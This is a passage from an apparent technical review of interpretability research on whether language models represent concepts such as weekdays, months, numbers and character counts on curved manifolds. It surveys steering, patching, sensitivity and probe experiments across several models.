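Accuracy on held-out works is better evidence than the appearance of the functions. The probe is biased towards smooth functions and constrained to make them uncorrelated with each other, so it will tend to return a line, then an arch, then an S-shape for almost any ordered data. It would also round off the corners if the underlying shape were a staircase.

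The assumption of independence may also fail. For example, if the books in the dataset were older on average than the songs, part of the curve for time could represent the difference between books and songs. Modell also notes that the probe may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, and that with fewer examples one may need to reduce the dimensions with PCA first.

### Local directions and irregular tokens

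Mackey and colleagues' method separates straight parts of an activation from curved ones. It requires the tangent space at each activation, meaning the directions in which the activation can vary locally, but no labels or list of shapes. The researchers estimated tangent spaces by running PCA on each activation's nearest neighbours. They also estimated them by taking the differences between similar tokens at the input and using the network's derivatives to calculate what those differences become at a later layer.

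In the researchers' small network for addition modulo 53, where they knew which parts were circles, carrying the differences forward recovered the correct directions almost perfectly. Using nearest neighbours was noisier because the neighbours often came from different pieces of the activation set. In an SAE with 28 atoms trained on this network, 22 atoms covered the circles and six covered the straight features. The share of an atom perpendicular to the local directions almost exactly predicted how much of it belonged to the circles (R² = 0.999).

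That network had 16 dimensions and needed only 12, so it could keep everything perpendicular, which a language model can't do. The circles were also nearly perfect, which is the ideal case for the method. In a language model, nobody knows the correct division, so it is hard to tell a curve from an error in the estimated directions.

Carrying token differences forward also treats the token embeddings, the vectors a model starts with, as points on a smooth surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a flat sheet, doubling r multiplies the count by four, and in a solid block by eight. In general, the count grows as r to the power of the dimension, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. If the slope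 changes significantly within a small enough radius, the surroundings of that token can't be a gently curved manifold.

The researchers also tested a looser hypothesis, called a fibre bundle, which allows the set of points to have some thickness, like a ribbon that looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from further away. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise.

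| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle (small r, larger r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand, but a single irregular point is enough to refute the claim that all the embeddings lie on one smooth manifold. The estimated dimension also varies widely. In Mistral, it ranges from 9 to 220 for the middle half of tokens at small distances. Many of the irregular tokens are fragments of words or can only begin a word.

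The test can't show that the other 99.9% of tokens have smooth surroundings, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it. Where the test does reject a manifold, it doesn't identify what the embeddings form instead. The result also depends on how sharply Robinson and colleagues allow a manifold to bend, a limit they set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A more sharply curved manifold could still fit. They expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they leave experiments on this to future work.

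The result covers the whole vocabulary before any layer has processed it, so it has little bearing on whether the twelve months form a ring, which usually appears in the middle of the network. It also doesn't favour straight features over curved ones, because activations wouldn't form a single smooth manifold in either case. Under the linear representation hypothesis, they lie on many flat pieces that meet at edges. With curved features, as Bhalla and colleagues describe them, they form an additive mixture of manifolds.

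### Maps that can fit any structure

W in SMDS is too flexible in some cases, and a non-linear map is far more flexible. In two or more dimensions, a smooth, invertible map can move twelve distinct points to any twelve distinct positions, so it can place the months on a circle in calendar order or in alphabetical order. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem affects interventions.

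Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher trains an invertible map φ that translates activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values from another input and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. If the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, the intervention counts as a success.

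Sutter and colleagues prove that, if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task achieves a perfect score on every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always have different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text. φ can then act as a lookup table, rearranging the activations so that every swap produces an activation from which the network happens to give the required answer.

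This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they proposed for this task checks whether the names repeat in the same order or in reverse. With non-linear maps, this algorithm matched Pythia language models almost perfectly even when their weights were random, so the models could not have learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task.

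Allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, which is the point in dispute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some independent support. It notes that neuroscientists use linear readability as a rough guide to what later parts of a system can easily use. It also says that no pretrained language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although it accepts Engels and colleagues' circles as multi-dimensional linear features.

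*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can mislead, using a network that contains an inert neuron. Suppose the output depends only on the coordinate x₁, which is negative for singular nouns and positive for plural ones. A neuron x₂ encodes gender as −3 or 3, but has no effect on the rest of the network. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (−1, 3) into the activation (−1, −3) gives (2, 0), which produces the output for a plural noun. Both original nouns are singular and differ only in gender, so gender appears to control the output even though it normally has no effect on it.

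Another reply is to test the map on cases it hasn't seen, since the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues measured their scores on held-out examples, and the random models still passed. Holding out whole values is a stricter test, for example fitting a circle to ten months and checking where the other two land. A random split of sentences, like the one Tiblias and colleagues used, can put the same date in both halves.

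Interventions are not enough by themselves to rule out an artefact. The random models passed an intervention test, but Sutter and colleagues had trained φ to make those interventions succeed. It is fairer to fit the shape to the activations alone and only then intervene. Modell's steering experiment did this, since the probe was trained without the model's answers. Steering towards a chosen year worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. It had no effect from layer 20 onwards, even though the year could still be read from the activations there.

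## Whether the points between known values mean anything

Even when the ring in a plot is real, researchers usually know only a few points on it. The weekday circle is known from seven centroids, and any curve drawn through them is a guess about the points in between. This circle has become the test case for whether those points mean anything in a network.

### What continuity requires

A regular heptagon and a circle can both pass through the same seven points, one for each day of the week. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the heptagon is 0.90 radii from the centre and the circle is 1 radius from it. Researchers usually fit a spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces. The smoothness comes from the fitting method, so it isn't evidence about the network.

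A precise definition also leaves the question open. Modell defines a manifold as what results when each value of a concept has its own vector and close values have close vectors, much as in the earlier account of features as metric spaces. If the concept is the time of the week, the manifold is a full loop. If it is the day of the week, the seven values are isolated, so any assignment of vectors to them counts as continuous, and the manifold is just seven points. The disagreement is therefore about which of these concepts the network represents.

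In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that points all along a fitted curve correspond to meaningful values. They think this belief requires evidence both that some real inputs produce activations between the known points and that those activations affect the model's output as in-between values would.

### The evidence for a continuous week

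Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their initial weekday activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations from layer 30 in the plane of the weekday circle. The activations for "very early" moved towards the previous day and those for "very late" towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. We would expect these shifts if the circle represented time, but the researchers didn't test whether the model uses them.

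The other main evidence comes from steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a spline through the weekday centroids at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved an activation along the spline, probability shifted smoothly from each day to the next.

Smooth outputs are weak evidence that the points between known values mean anything when the intervention is close to the output. Suppose the last few layers turn a position α between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1) into log-odds of 4 − 8α in favour of Monday. As α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, the probability of Monday falls smoothly from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%, even if no text ever produces an activation between the two days.

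Sensible answers aren't enough to show that a point between known values means something, either. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a prompt with a point on the straight line between the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas". No token has such a vector. Llama 3 8B still treated every point on the line as a fruit, and its answer to whether the fruit was red changed smoothly from yes to no. When asked for the fruit's most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" near the middle of the line. The researchers conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

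A simpler explanation is that both apples and bananas can be green. Suppose a model gives apples a 60% chance of being red, 35% green and 5% yellow, and gives bananas the same figures with red and yellow swapped. Averaging the log-probabilities makes green the most likely colour, at 50%, even if the model has no representation of an intermediate fruit. So a network's outputs can change smoothly and look plausible at a point that doesn't represent anything.

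### Steering early and steering late

Gupta and colleagues repeated the weekday steering much earlier in the network, with many layers left to process the result. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and report most results for Llama. Their prompts combined 20 sentence templates with the seven days, as in "On Monday, she missed her train." They chose these sentences because a question about weekdays forces the model to name a day, which could make the output look discrete. The seven weekday tokens together have 74% of the probability at the answer position in Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, but only 2% at the end of these sentences.

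They averaged the activations for each day and fitted a closed cubic spline σ(u) through the seven centroids, where u measures progress around the week. To steer a sentence about day s, they replaced its activation a at the weekday token with

x = a + σ(u) − cₛ

where cₛ is the centroid for day s. This moves the activation around the ring but keeps whatever else distinguishes that sentence. They intervened at layer 2 and measured the effect at the final full stop, both on the residual stream at layer 28 and on the model's predictions.

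Equal steps around the ring barely changed the predictions near each weekday but changed them quickly in between, so a graph of the total change looks like a staircase. This contrast grew from layer to layer. When the researchers steered at layer 28 instead, the change was much smoother.

Both results are possible because several layers that each have a gradual effect can together produce a sharp step, as happens when the S-shaped curve 3x² − 2x³ described earlier is applied repeatedly. If the position α passes through three layers that each apply this curve before it becomes log-odds, the probability of Monday at α = 0.4 is 92%, compared with 69% without those layers. The same path between two days can therefore look smooth when we steer at a late layer and step-like when we steer at an early one.

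The researchers also found steps with Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions when they steered the weekday token at layer 2, whereas steering the answer position at layer 28 gave a smooth change. These two tests differ in both token and layer. Steering the weekday token produced the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never from layer 22 onwards, presumably because the model had already moved the information elsewhere. Steering the answer position had no such effect before layer 18. Wurgaft and colleagues were therefore steering the model's answer just before the output, rather than its representation of the day in the question.

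### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues next measured how strongly the network responds to very small changes. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that describes how each coordinate at layer 28 responds to each coordinate at layer 2. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures overall sensitivity, weighting all directions equally. They computed this norm at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre, up to 1.6 times its radius.

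Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like spokes. Earlier work on activation plateaus found that networks are less sensitive around real activations than around artificial ones, so Gupta and colleagues take the spokes as a sign that only the seven weekdays are natural states.

The size of the effect depends greatly on the direction of the small change. The table gives sensitivity between weekdays divided by sensitivity at weekdays, so 1 means no difference:

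| Direction of change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction perpendicular to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large values in the top row show that the network has fairly sharp boundaries between days. But a boundary between Monday and Tuesday needn't make the network more sensitive to unrelated changes. The random direction is therefore a better test of whether points between days are unlike the activations the network normally processes. In that direction, the effect is small in Llama, moderate in Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

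The seven weekday tokens could also explain some of the pattern, because moving around the ring strongly changes their scores even when none is a likely next word. When the researchers removed these tokens from the output and measured again, the overall response was much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks were clearest in the scores of tokens unrelated to weekdays, whose output vectors were no more similar to the weekdays' vectors than random tokens' vectors were.

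This control accounts for the words the model might produce, but not for the word it has just read. At layer 2, the activation at "Monday" probably still mainly reflects which token is there, and no token lies between "Monday" and "Tuesday". Some of the steps could therefore be boundaries between words. Gupta and colleagues accept that a concept with discrete values is especially likely to look discrete. They also caution that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

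### What could lie between Monday and Tuesday

The other experiments don't depend on how we interpret sensitivity. If the points between known values mean something, some input should produce activations there, and a mention of the time of day is the obvious candidate.

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and examined the activations at the weekday. The first principal component almost entirely tracked the hour, and the next two contained the weekday ring. The main direction for the hour was at 88° to the plane of the ring, so the model stores the time of day almost independently of the day of the week.

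A small part of the variation did fall within the plane, and in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported. Early times moved a weekday towards the previous day, and late times moved it towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. If position on the ring tracked time continuously through the week, with noon at each weekday's centroid, 11 pm would be about 24° from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", also shifted weekdays about as much as the time of day did.

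The researchers then tested whether the model uses the shift. They took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's average predicted hour, counting 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the weekday halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). On a continuous weekly clock, the same move would change the time by 12 hours.

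They also took the average difference between activations for late and early times, removed the part that ran along the ring, and steered by the same distance in the remaining direction. This shifted the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign, while a random direction had almost no effect. The model therefore has a usable representation of the time of day other than the position on the weekday ring.

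**Uncertainty about the day** is another possible meaning of the points between weekdays. If a network represented uncertainty as an average of the weekday vectors, weighted by probability, a 50/50 split between two days would give a point halfway between them in angle. On a regular heptagon, that point would be closer to the centre than either day, by 10% for neighbouring days, 38% for days two apart and 78% for days three apart.

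To test for such mixtures, the researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They measured activations at the final full stop. When the wording favoured neither day, activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it left no doubt about the day, but their angle from the nearest weekday was no larger. These activations formed two groups, one near each day's spoke, instead of filling the space between them. As the wording came to favour the other day, most activations appeared on that day's spoke and moved outwards.

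The average of the two groups would lie between the spokes, so this is another case where a centroid can misrepresent individual activations. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. But the spokes for neighbouring days were too close together for the groups to separate cleanly, so the experiment is least informative about the gaps that matter most to whether the week is represented continuously.

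Researchers can search more broadly with ordinary text because they don't have to guess what might fill the gaps between known values. Gupta and colleagues collected 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analysed the remaining 32,799.

Before correction, these activations appeared to fill the gaps between weekdays. Activations for the same weekday had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring weekdays were only 0.90 radii apart. The preceding text might have moved all seven weekdays in the same direction, which would blur the plot without giving the gaps any meaning. To remove any such shift, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average activation across all seven versions.

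The subtraction removes any movement that all seven days share. It wouldn't remove a rotation, which moves days on opposite sides of the ring in opposite directions and so leaves their average unchanged. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven separate clusters. Each weekday is about 0.45 radii from the midpoint between it and its neighbour, so few activations can have been midway between two days.

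Word order limits what both the clock-time sentences and the web excerpts can show. A language model reads from left to right, so in "Monday at midnight" the activation at "Monday" can't reflect the time. The model could still combine the day and time at a later word, but there is little sign of this on the weekday ring, which shrank to about a tenth of its size at the tokens after the weekday in web text.

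These experiments are good evidence that the weekday ring in Llama has seven meaningful positions. The time-of-day result is the strongest evidence because it compares the ring with a direction that does change the predicted hour. But the researchers ran this comparison only on Llama, and all their experiments concern one concept.

### Quantities that really are continuous

The same tests should give different results for temperature, colour or position. Suppose we fit a curve through the centroids for 0°C, 10°C, 20°C and 30°C. Activations for 14°C should fall on the curve between 10°C and 20°C, although we didn't use them to fit it. Steering to that point should make the model behave as if the temperature were 14°C.

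Sensitivity can vary across the temperature range, since a model might reasonably respond more to a change near freezing. But the regions of low sensitivity shouldn't depend on which temperatures we sampled. If they moved to 5°C, 15°C and 25°C when we fitted the curve through those values instead, the fitting method would be the likely cause. Written temperatures are made of discrete tokens, so a language model might have a small plateau at each whole degree and still treat temperature as continuous on a larger scale.

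The clearest positive examples come from image models. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 plain images in different colours into the compressed space where the image generator FLUX.1 creates pictures. They found that three dimensions contained essentially all the variation. One dimension ran from dark to light, and the other two arranged the hues in a circle, with stronger colours further from the centre.

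They then fixed the positions of only six hues, plus black and white, and interpolated all other colours. Red has a hue of 0° and yellow has a hue of 60°, so a point a quarter of the way from red to yellow should have a hue of 15°, a reddish orange. The researchers used this map to predict the colours of unfinished images and to set them to chosen colours, including ones between the six hues. Here, the points between known values do have the expected meaning. But the encoder is trained to preserve colours closely enough to rebuild the image, so a continuous code is much less surprising than in a language model.

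Wurgaft and colleagues tested a small network that predicts the next frame of a simple game in which a car has to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's positions into bins, fitted a curve through the average activation for each bin, and steered along it in 20 steps. The decoded images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. This is better evidence than a smooth change in the probabilities of two weekdays, because an image can show the car at an intermediate position, whereas there is no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday.

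Bhalla and colleagues grouped prompts about temperatures in Fahrenheit into 5 to 10 bins, interpolated between the bins' centroids at layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". They did the same for colours, using numerical colour codes and the words from "red" to "purple". The probabilities changed smoothly in both cases. They also changed smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday, which are discrete, so this test can't distinguish a continuous variable from a discrete one. Bhalla and colleagues didn't repeat the test in an early layer or measure sensitivity along the curves.

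*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, has a similar limitation. It steered models with random points along splines for weekdays and years, including points between centroids, and checked the text they wrote. Spline steering was competitive with the best other methods. But the benchmark's concept score measures whether the text mentions the concept at all, so a point between Monday and Tuesday can score well if the model writes about either day, or even about Friday. To test continuity, the benchmark would have to check whether the value in the text matches the position on the curve.

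The lists of random numbers that Sarfati and colleagues used would allow a stricter test, because their mean can take any value. Curves for the mean and the spread didn't correctly predict the centroids for other combinations of mean and spread, so interpolation can fail even when the quantities are continuous. To test a single curve, researchers could leave out some intermediate means when fitting it, then steer the model to those means.

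## Whether networks compute with the curved shape

A network can store a quantity on a curve without using the curvature in its computation. Later layers might read only one straight direction, or convert the value into another form before calculating with it. Patching alone rarely shows which of these happens, because it usually replaces the whole flat subspace that contains the curve. A few studies have therefore traced a simple task through the attention heads and neurons that perform it.

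### Adding on a clock

The idea that networks calculate with circles comes from small transformers that learned to add modulo a fixed number, as we do with hours on a clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that such a network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network has only the coordinates of these points, but it can combine them with the formulas

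cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 8 + 6, the result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock, so the sum wraps around without a separate step. These networks depend on their circles. As described earlier, removing the ring from a network that added modulo 113 cut its accuracy to 3%.

The circle alone doesn't determine the algorithm, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) point out in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that some small transformers use the rival "Pizza" algorithm, which works with half the summed angle. Averaging the points for 8 and 6 gives (−0.75, −0.43), at 210°, which is half the sum of 240° and 180°. The neurons then only have to double the angle.

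### Counting characters to the end of a line

The best evidence that a large language model computes with a curve is Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, calculate the remaining space, and check whether the next word fits. In the main example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word needs 10 characters but only 8 remain, so the model predicts a line break.

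The character count starts from the token vectors, which already contain each token's length. Five attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a rough total. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. For example, a head might attend to the line break for four tokens and then be able to spread its attention over eight. An average token has about four characters, so this head would indicate about 16 characters while it attends to the line break and about 48 afterwards. Each head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

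The output of each of these heads lies almost along a straight line. The curve appears only when the model adds the outputs together, because each head responds most over a different stretch of the line of text. A single head can't produce the curve, since it only averages its inputs and applies a linear map. Heads in the second layer then make the estimate of the count more accurate. The five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the two layers reach 0.97.

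The line-break token at the end of each earlier line stores that line's width on a second, similar curve. The model has to compare the current count on the first curve with the width on the second to detect that the line is nearing its limit. An attention head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and an earlier activation by another, and attends more strongly when the dot product of the results is large. In what Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

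Suppose each character corresponds to 2° on a circle, so that a count of 45 is at 90° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If the head rotates every count by 10°, the count of 45 lines up with the width of 50, and the count of 95 lines up with the width of 100. The head's score is then highest with five characters left, whatever the width. With 30 characters left, the two points are 50° apart and the score is still 64% of its maximum. Adding a second circle that turns five times as fast, as in the four-dimensional curve described earlier, reduces this to 15%, so the extra bends make the head more precise.

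If the points lay on a straight line, the score couldn't peak at five characters before the limit, because a dot product can only rise or fall steadily along a line.

A single boundary head isn't enough, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the nearby values. Late in the network, the space left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, so this last step relies on hardly any curvature, while the earlier step relies on strong curvature. On real text, the flat boundary distinguished the places that needed a line break from the others with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and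 1 is perfect).

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Removing the six dimensions that contain the count curve from an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, within the same six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

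The researchers also built an equivalent of an optical illusion. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks a position in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the length of the line made these heads attend to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

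These interventions confirm where the count is and which heads produce it, but they would probably give similar results if the model arranged the counts differently within the same six dimensions. The evidence for the curve itself comes from the boundary heads' weights, which line up the two curves at a fixed offset, whereas a random head's weights in the same layer don't. No linear map can slide most rippled curves along themselves, so most don't allow this alignment. Curves made of sine and cosine waves do, and the count curve is close to being such a curve. Waves explain at most 10 percentage points less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number.

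The whole computation can also be described in terms of separate features. The ten dictionary features that reproduce the count curve each cover a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and others cover ranges of line widths. In that description, a boundary head attends strongly when, for example, a feature for "35–50 characters so far" and one for "the previous line had 40–60" are both active. Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true. They found the mechanism through the features, after an attempt with probes and patching had made little progress. But the features split one rotation into a large table of pairwise interactions, a drawback the paper calls a "complexity tax". The advantage of the curve is therefore that it explains the same weights more simply, but researchers can use it only when they know which quantity to plot.

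### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in three language models that had learned ordinary addition from text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and one circle together make a helix, and the researchers also call a line with four circles a helix. The number 14 is at 144° on the period-10 circle, the same point as 4 and 24, and at 50.4° on the period-100 circle. Whole numbers occupy only ten points on the period-10 circle and two opposite points on the period-2 circle. The period-2 circle is therefore effectively a straight direction that separates odd from even numbers.

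To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation there with the fitted helix's point for the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. For comparison, they also used the real activation, its nine leading principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives each substitute's effect in GPT-J as a percentage of the real activation's effect, using the best layer for each:

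| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Nine components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix restored most of the real activation's effect and did better than the principal components. The line contributed little, since the circles alone did almost as well. Helices fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the flexibility of the fit alone doesn't explain the result. But for division by 5, a polynomial, which has no circles, did exactly as well as the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may have further structure that other tasks use.

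They then traced addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b was a better substitute for the last token's activation than 27 principal components. The inputs to the most important neurons rise and fall with the same four periods. When they replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

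The researchers don't know how the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that the MLPs use the formulas for adding angles, but couldn't isolate that calculation in the network. Their evidence establishes the step's input and output, but the Pizza algorithm shows that different calculations can produce the same output from the same input. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

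### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. If language models added with circles, we would expect the model to move six steps around the circle of months instead.

They first located the calculation by training small subspaces in which swapping the activation between two prompts would change only the month, only the number of months to add, or only the answer. At the last token, they could swap the month and the number separately just before the MLP in layer 18, with success rates of 93% and 98%. Just after the MLP, they could swap the answer instead, with a success rate of 85%. Weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums followed the same pattern in the same layer.

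A search found the circle of months at the word "August" in every layer, but at the last token it found the circle reliably only in layers 22–25, well after the model had produced the answer. The search covered only the first five principal components, so it doesn't prove by itself that the circle plays no part in the addition.

Swapping activations between different tasks gave much stronger evidence. When the researchers moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", with accuracy close to its usual level on such questions. In the other direction, they moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. Across all month questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never answered with a month.

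The swaps also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of months. The subspaces were trained on each task separately, so nothing in their training would have made a month question produce a number.

The model's mistakes fit this account. It was right every time when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was higher. If it were moving around a circle, the starting month should make no difference. When the model got a month question wrong, the swap into an ordinary sum still revealed the correct total 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

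The sum itself does have a circular form, but with the periods of base-10 numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to read the sine and cosine of the total for many periods. The clearest circles had periods of 2, 5 and 10, with longer ones of 20, 50 and 100. Totals of 4 (April) and 14 (February) fall at the same point on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the model needs a longer period to separate them. The short periods keep neighbouring totals apart. Consecutive numbers are only 3.6° apart on a circle with period 100, but 36° with period 10 and 180° with period 2.

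Setting these sines and cosines to the values for a chosen total also steered the answers about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size for this to work, and it largely failed on some prompts. Other parts of the activation evidently also influence the answer.

Finally, the researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, whose outputs point mostly into the subspace for the sum. Turning them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while turning off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups. The activations in each group repeat with one of the periods, and the group writes to the circle with that period. For 18 + 4, for example, the outputs of the period-10 group add up to an arrow that points at 2. Two of the neurons distinguish only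 odd from even, and turning off these two made the model put more probability on the neighbouring, wrong answers.

These neurons also help explain the step missing from the helix study. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the activation. When the question is about months, days or hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number to add. The formulas for adding angles require this kind of product. The match is suggestive, but in ordinary sums both readings depend on both numbers, and the researchers don't show that the neurons follow the formulas exactly.

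The base-10 account fits weekdays less well. Their numbering was shifted by four, so that Monday counted as 5, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not study how 14 is converted to February.

These findings are compatible with the earlier experiment by Engels and colleagues, in which moving the activation at "Monday" to another day's point on the weekday circle changed the answer. That experiment shows the model gets the starting day from the plane of the circle, but not that it then moves around the circle. The model could identify the day from any arrangement that keeps the days apart.

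### Comparing two numbers

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task in which only numerical order matters. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". They collected activations for 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders, giving 2,000 ordered pairs. The two numbers always had different first digits, because Qwen reads and writes numbers one digit at a time.

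The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, as in other models. To find out which part of the curve matters, the researchers took a prompt such as (12, 61), whose answer is the larger number, 61, and replaced part of the activation at "12" with its value from the prompt (99, 61). If that part represents the size of the first number, the model should now treat the first number as the larger one. The model answered "12", which shows that it first decides which position holds the larger number and then copies the number at that position.

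The table shows how often such replacements switched the answer in 400 test cases, depending on which number differed between the two prompts:

| Part replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94% | not tested |
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7% | not tested |
| One direction at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79% |
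| Two directions at the second number, layer 14 | 81% | 95% |
| Whole activation at the second number, after layer 14 | 83% | 99% |
| One direction at the second number, after layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

From these results and the model's weights, Hindupur and colleagues reconstruct the algorithm. By layer 13, the size of each number is available along a single direction. One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second and writes it along a new direction, almost perpendicular to the one for the second number. The activation there now contains

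v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

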